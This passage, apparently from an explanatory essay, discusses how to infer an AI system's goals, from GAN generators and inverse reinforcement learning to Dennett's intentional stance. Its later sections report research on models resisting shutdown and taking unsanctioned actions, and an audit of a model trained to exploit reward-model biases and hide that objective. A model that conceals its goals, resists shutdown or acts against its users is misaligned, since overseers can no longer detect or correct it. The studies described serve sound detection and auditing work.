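Researchers who control a model's training can rerun it with a different prompt or reward and compare the results. Someone judging a single deployed model can usually examine only its behaviour, and sometimes its weights. The generator of a GAN is a useful first example because its training is well understood.

### A generator after its discriminator has gone

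After training, engineers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator. To make a picture, they run a list of random numbers through the generator once. The weights no longer change, so the same list always gives the same picture. Goodfellow and colleagues counted the single pass as an advantage over earlier generative models that needed a long chain of random steps for each sample.

People describe the finished generator as fooling a discriminator, as matching the distribution of the training pictures, or as computing a fixed function from lists of numbers to pictures. All three descriptions are roughly right when the noise is drawn as it was in training, but they predict different things. If the generator fools a discriminator, each picture should pass the discriminator it trained against. This is a weak prediction, since Arjovsky and Bottou found that a freshly trained discriminator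 could still spot generated pictures. If the generator matches the distribution, the proportions should also be right, so if a tenth of the training digits are sevens, about a tenth of the generated digits should be sevens too.

That second prediction is hard to check in detail, because the generator contains no formula for the probability of a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated the probabilities by placing a small bell curve around each of many generated samples and measuring how much probability the combined curves gave to real test pictures. They admit that this method is noisy and works poorly for data with many dimensions. The third description predicts the exact picture, but only for someone who runs the network.

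Unusual noise shows a further difference between the descriptions. A list of 100 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, treated as a vector, nearly always has a length close to 10. If an engineer multiplies every number by five, the length is about 50, which practically never occurred in training. The function the generator computes determines what happens next. Fooling a discriminator and matching a distribution both describe ordinary draws, so neither lets us predict the result. StyleGAN, a well-known face generator, first rescales every list to a standard length, so multiplying by five changes nothing. A generator without that step might produce a distorted picture. A list of zeros is also very unusual, even though zero is the most likely value for each number separately, but StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version, turns it into an ordinary face.

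The descriptions also differ about further training. If the discriminator has been deleted, nobody can compute the generator's loss, so there is no gradient and the weights don't change. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that if the discriminator is frozen instead, the generator keeps lowering its loss while its pictures get worse. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator can turn many different lists into the same picture, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

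| Description | Ordinary noise | Unusual noise | More training against a frozen discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools a discriminator | Passes the one it trained with | No prediction | Fools that one more and more |
| Matches a distribution | Realistic pictures in the right proportions | No prediction | Wrongly predicts that pictures stay good |
| Computes a function | The network's output | The network's output | No prediction without the loss |

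So "it fools a discriminator" is a good description of the pressure on the generator during training, but not of the finished network. The finished generator receives no information about any discriminator, and no change to a discriminator could affect its output. It has no goal in the sense used here. It can always be described as a function from inputs to outputs, but so can a chess engine, so we can't use that description to identify which systems have goals.

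### Sampling a face and searching for one

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses machine-generated faces as evidence about how well machines might learn human values. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. If a description of what people want omits one component, such as their dislike of boredom, the best future by that description might be one pleasant moment repeated forever.

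Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But while a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, a network trained on many photographs doesn't make that kind of mistake. She showed eight faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that ran a StyleGAN, and said she hadn't picked the best ones. Almost none of the site's faces were obviously misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. If an AI learned her values as well as such systems learn faces, she thought, it might carry them out better than she does.

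Critics answered that this compares two different tasks. The website draws a typical face, whereas an AI that chooses plans by their score looks for the highest-scoring plan. The equivalent task would be searching for the image that a face detector scores highest. Older experiments of that kind produced dreamlike images full of distorted features.

A small example shows that the problem doesn't depend on the detector being badly trained. Suppose every image has a single feature x. For faces, x follows a bell curve of width 1 centred at 2, and for other images, one centred at −2. The best possible detector reports the logarithm of how much more likely x is under the first curve than under the second:

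[(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²]/2 = 4x.

A typical face, at x = 2, scores 8, which means a probability of 0.9997 that it is a face. An image at x = 20 scores 80, although it lies 18 widths from the centre of the faces and no real face would look like that. The detector's classification is still correct, because if the image had to come from one of the two sources, it would more probably be a face. The detector has learned where the boundary between the sources is, and a search for the highest score moves away from that boundary without limit.

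Some of the disagreement came from confusing the highest-scoring face with the most probable one. One participant correctly pointed out that setting StyleGAN's random numbers to their most probable values gives a normal face, but the critics meant the highest-scoring face. Those values don't quite give the most probable picture either. For example, if a generator takes a number z from a standard bell curve and outputs e^z, the most probable z is 0, which gives an output of 1. But the output's probability density peaks at about 0.37, because the function squeezes outputs closer together there.

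Defenders of Grace's comparison replied that a planner needn't search for the highest score. Some image generators combine a model of realistic pictures with a classifier that steers them towards a request, and an AI could choose plans in a similar way. The earlier formula for reward with a KL penalty shows how far this steering can move the output. If the realistic pictures are the faces above and the reward is the score 4x, the target distribution is a bell curve centred at 2 + 4/β. With β at 4, the centre moves only from 2 to 3 and the pictures are still fairly ordinary, but with β at 0.4 it moves to 12.

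The critics accepted that the penalty keeps outputs realistic, but said it does this by keeping them typical. This does little harm with faces. But a plan to do something nobody has done before is atypical by definition, so a penalty strong enough to make the score safe to optimise might also rule out the plan. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every sort of image except faces would produce nightmarish results when a classifier steered it towards faces, though nobody in the exchange tested this.

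Two further differences weaken the comparison. People can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, but a plan can look good to everyone who reviews it and still turn out badly. A single bad decision by a powerful system might also do harm, whereas one green face in a million does not. Neither difference refutes Grace's narrower claim, which has held up well, that networks trained on many examples seldom leave out a major component of what they learn.

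But a system can use a good model of faces in different ways. The same network can draw typical faces or supply images to a search for the highest-scoring one. A language model might likewise represent human values accurately without acting on them, just as it represented David's ambition in the story about the job. Finding an accurate concept inside a model is therefore only part of identifying its goal. We also need to know how the whole system uses that concept to choose its actions.

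### Why behaviour doesn't determine a goal

Since an inner concept isn't enough to identify the goal, a natural alternative is to infer it from the system's choices. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If the agent behaves as well as possible, an observer can infer from each choice that the expected future reward after the chosen action is at least as high as after any other.

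A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these conditions, because every policy then earns the same total. Any other constant reward works too. If an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step whatever it does, and each later reward counts for 0.9 times the one before, every policy earns a total of 10. A robot that tidies a kitchen perfectly is therefore also behaving optimally for a constant reward, which has nothing to do with kitchens.

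Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to distinguish. A year earlier, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown that one can take any bounded function Φ of the agent's state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run starting in s₀, the additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything else cancels. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. One robot might get a reward only for reaching its charger, and another might also gain reward for approaching it and lose reward for moving away. If the extra rewards have this form, both should behave identically, and no observation of their behaviour can reveal which reward they had.

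Ng and Russell suggested choosing rewards under which the agent's actions do much better than the alternatives, and preferring rewards that are zero in most states. The first rule excludes constant rewards, but both are assumptions about what rewards are usually like. An observer who can change the environment will be better able to identify the agent's goal. In Hubinger and colleagues' example of the button and the lamp, someone could cut the wire between them. An agent that wanted light should stop pressing the button once it notices, while one that wanted to press the button should continue.

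Even this test assumes that the agent is competent. An agent that goes on pressing might want light but be slow to learn. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this difficulty by splitting an agent into a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose a beginner at chess keeps losing her queen. She may want to win but plan badly, want to lose her queen and plan well, or want nothing and move by reflex. With a suitable planner, each explanation fits every move she makes and every move she would make in any other position.

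Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't help to identify the goal behind it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the beginner's behaviour has 1,000 bits. An explanation that she moves by reflex, following that program, is only slightly longer. So is an explanation that she plans perfectly and is rewarded for making the moves the program gives. The ordinary explanation, that she wants to win but makes certain typical errors, must contain enough information to reproduce the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than 1,000 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer, because it also records which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary explanation, and may count against it.

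All the explanations predict the same next move from the beginner, so we don't need to choose between them to predict it. But they predict different moves once her planning improves. She will start to protect her queen if she wanted to win, whereas a wish to lose it would lead her to lose it sooner. Developers face this problem whenever they give a model more time to think or build a stronger successor. They need to know whether the model's odd behaviour was an error or an aim to predict what will happen, and they can't determine that from its behaviour so far.

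The proof treats the agent as a black box, so looking inside could help. An engineer who found one component that scores chess positions and another that searches through moves would have good reason to call the first the goal. But the engineer would still be assuming what a goal looks like inside a machine, and many networks may not have such separate components. Some agents may not have a single goal at all. Grace describes an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. No assignment of values to the four fruits can match these preferences, because apples would have to be worth more than themselves.

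### Goals as descriptions that predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an answer to much of this decades earlier. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the state of every part. From the design stance, we assume the system works as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, we assume it has certain beliefs and goals and will act sensibly given them. On his view, a system has a goal if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour and we would lose something by giving it up.

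A chess engine passes this test easily. When its king is in check and only one legal move avoids losing at once, a spectator who knows nothing about the program can predict the move by assuming that the engine wants to win. Predicting it from the circuits would take an enormous calculation. A thermostat barely passes, because "it wants the room to be 20 degrees" is no more informative than "it turns the heating on below 20". The finished generator fails, because saying that it wants to fool a discriminator adds nothing to our predictions of its output for ordinary noise and gives us no predictions for unusual noise.

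Dennett's test also explains why nobody takes the constant reward seriously. It fits everything the kitchen robot does, but it would fit any other behaviour equally well, so it predicts nothing. The test is less helpful when two goals predict equally well. Dennett accepted that there is sometimes no further fact about which is correct. That view is reasonable for a thermostat but less satisfactory for Hubinger and colleagues' robot, which visits corner A during training so that it can go to corner B afterwards. The better description of its behaviour in training, that its goal is to reach corner A, is wrong about what it does next.

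The usual objection is that the intentional stance reveals nothing about the mechanism. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but it does no reasoning. Grace describes a more practical version, a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". In a normal house, it would behave as if its goal were a tidy house. But no process inside it searches for ways to achieve that, so she wouldn't expect it to find strange new ones or to pursue tidiness reliably in unfamiliar circumstances.

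A follower of Dennett can reply that this difference in mechanism is also a difference in behaviour, if we look at enough situations. In a house with an unfamiliar layout, the robot's rules will fail where a planner would adapt. This reply seems right, but the mechanism still matters in practice because developers can't observe a model in every situation before they deploy it. Knowing the mechanism can let them predict in which untested situations their description of the model will fail.

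Grace places such systems on a range. A thermostat is at one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. The system at the far end takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including building a mining empire to pay for it. All of them "have the goal" of a warm room in some sense. She suspects that customers will often prefer systems well short of the far end, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If she is right, we could identify a model's goal and still not know how far the model will go to achieve it.

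### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned part of Dennett's idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It applies to a candidate goal, written as a utility function. For each level of utility the agent could reach, they consider the most random behaviour that reaches it. Each of these behaviours serves as a forecast of what the agent will do. The agent's score is the advantage of the best such forecast over a uniform guess:

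E[ ln(forecast probability of the action) − ln(1/n) ],

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over the agent's real behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. If the candidate goal is to get the cheese, the best forecast gives a probability of 0.9 to the side with the cheese. The score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A mouse that always found the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two actions. If the candidate goal is to go left, the score is zero, because the mouse goes left half the time. A constant utility also scores zero, because choosing a side at random achieves the same utility as the mouse's behaviour.

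The measure therefore excludes the empty goals that are a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, but it still depends on assumptions. If the researcher allows candidate goals like "do whatever this particular mouse does in each situation", any agent with fixed habits gets the maximum score. The spam filter would also score highly for the goal of sending emails with suspicious words to the spam folder. The definition covers low levels of utility as well as high ones, so a mouse that reliably runs away from cheese scores the same as one that reliably runs towards it. The researcher has to check separately which of these the mouse is doing. If the researcher tested Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent only on levels where the coin is at the right-hand wall, the agent would get identical scores for seeking the coin and for running to the wall.

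In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how much of its ability a language model uses to pursue a goal given in its prompt. They gave models tasks with blocks that required them to gather information, think carefully and carry out a plan. They first measured each model's skill on the separate subtasks and used this to predict how well it could do on the whole task. For example, if random choices would build a tower 10 units high, the model's skills should allow 20, and it builds one of 16, then it has achieved 60% of the possible improvement over random choices.

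Most of the models fell short of what their own skills allowed. Encouraging prompts helped only moderately, and a model's score was fairly consistent across tasks. Comparing a model's performance with its skills separates lack of effort from lack of ability, which a plain test score can't do, so it partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann's worry about confusing errors with aims. But the method depends on how well performance on the subtasks predicts performance on the whole task. A model that can measure a block and stack a block may be bad at remembering to do one before the other, and the method would count this as a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers also supplied the goals, so the tests don't show what a model pursues when nobody has told it what to do. Models have since become much more capable at long tasks, so the scores from early 2025 probably don't describe current systems.

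### Changing one feature of a situation at a time

The same behaviour can have several explanations. If a model resists shutdown in an experiment, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found an unusual prompt that could have pushed the model into almost anything. To tell such explanations apart, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how behaviour changes when one feature of the situation changes, in *Propensity Inference*.

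Researchers built 11 environments that give a model an opportunity to do something its users wouldn't approve of. In one, an assistant can fail to send an email that argues against buying computer chips. In another, a spam filter can wrongly classify a security alert about AI as spam. The researchers then varied 12 features independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goal. These included whether anyone threatened to replace the model, whether humans would review its actions, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included general instructions, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text.

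They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models and fitted a formula much like the spam filter's:

P(unsanctioned action) = σ(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where each c is the effect of one feature's setting. An effect of ln 2 doubles the odds, which moves a probability from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Strategic and non-strategic features turned out to have about equal power to explain what the models did. More capable models weren't more strategic overall, although there was some evidence that they responded more strongly to a conflict between their goal and that of the humans.

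These results are hard to explain if the model only calculates how to serve a hidden goal, since non-strategic features should then have little effect on its behaviour. They are equally hard to explain by habit alone. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the division between strategic and non-strategic features is a matter of judgement. One of the largest effects in the non-strategic group came from telling the model not to act in ways that humans would disapprove of, and that would also affect a model whose goal was to follow instructions.

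The models almost never misbehaved in the first versions of the environments, so Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted the environments until they did. A common mistake after such adjustments is to conclude that a feature caused the misbehaviour when it didn't. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario with a shutdown threat until a model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The misbehaviour will probably decline even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because the researcher selected a scenario whose exact combination of details happened to produce misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

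### Finding an objective that researchers planted

It is hard to tell whether a method for finding a model's goals works, because nobody knows what an ordinary model's goals are. In 2025, a team at Anthropic that included Samuel Marks, who later helped propose the persona selection model, addressed this by giving a language model a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it.

The objective was to do whatever reward models wrongly favour. The team wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit some of the biases. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits, because training had never rewarded those behaviours.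 The team also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

Four groups then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and they found the objective using methods that included searching the data, questioning the model, and examining its internal features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth group could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. Researchers later found that the model revealed more when they had it write the user's side of a conversation, which fits the idea that training had taught the Assistant, in particular, to conceal the objective.

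The audit shows that people can sometimes identify a model's goal even after training has taught the model to hide it. The groups' success may overstate how easy this is in ordinary cases. The training data contained documents that described the biases outright, so a search could lead straight to them. There would be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident during reinforcement learning. The investigators also knew there was a concerning behaviour to find, and they could stop once they found it. An auditor of a normal model has to decide when it is reasonable to conclude that there is nothing to find.

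### Recovering what the reward favoured

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, make a similar criticism of the audit, which looked for a single objective that its designers already knew. With their own method, Obj-Disco, they start without a list of candidate objectives. They take a reward model, which scores each answer without giving reasons, and try to express its scores as a weighted combination of a few objectives in plain English.

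The method builds the combination one objective at a time. It looks for prompts where the objectives found so far predict the reward badly, and shows a language model how the answers to these prompts changed during training. The language model proposes new objectives, and the method keeps the one that most reduces the remaining error. Suppose the first objective is "longer answers", which predicts a reward of 0.2 for short answers. If a short answer about picking a neighbour's lock gets 0.9, the error is 0.7, so the method is likely to include this answer among the next ones it examines. Before accepting an objective, the method checks that several other language models score answers on it similarly, and that the trained model's score on it changes predictably during training.

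To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the discovered objectives alone and scored it with the original reward model. It consistently got over 90% of the score of the model trained on the original reward. This figure overstates how much of the improvement was reproduced, because it includes what the model would have scored without training. If an untrained model scored 0.60 and the fully trained one 0.75, the untrained model would have 80% of the full score, and reaching 90% would take half of the improvement. In a separate test, people saw an answer from the model trained on the original reward and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the answer from Obj-Disco's model 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best alternative method and 20.6% for the model before training. The discovered objectives capture part of what changed in training but miss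 a good deal of it.

In a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, Obj-Disco found a preference for specific advice, longer answers and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts. It reported some misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials, so a developer who ran it once would have had a substantial chance of missing the problem. Checking a list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance revealed a misaligned objective 44.1% of the time, and asking a language model to suggest objectives from a sample of answers never did.

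Obj-Disco needs the reward signal and saved copies of the model from throughout training, so an outsider with only the finished model can't use it. When Chen and colleagues gave it just the first and last copies, it found the important misaligned behaviours in one trial out of four, compared with three out of four for the full method.

It also addresses a different question from the audit, namely what the reward favoured and how the model's answers changed in response. The same list of objectives could result whether the model gave permissive answers out of habit, because it expected a grader to like them, or because it was playing a permissive character. To tell these apart, researchers would still have to change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or change the character in its prompt, and see whether the permissiveness disappears.
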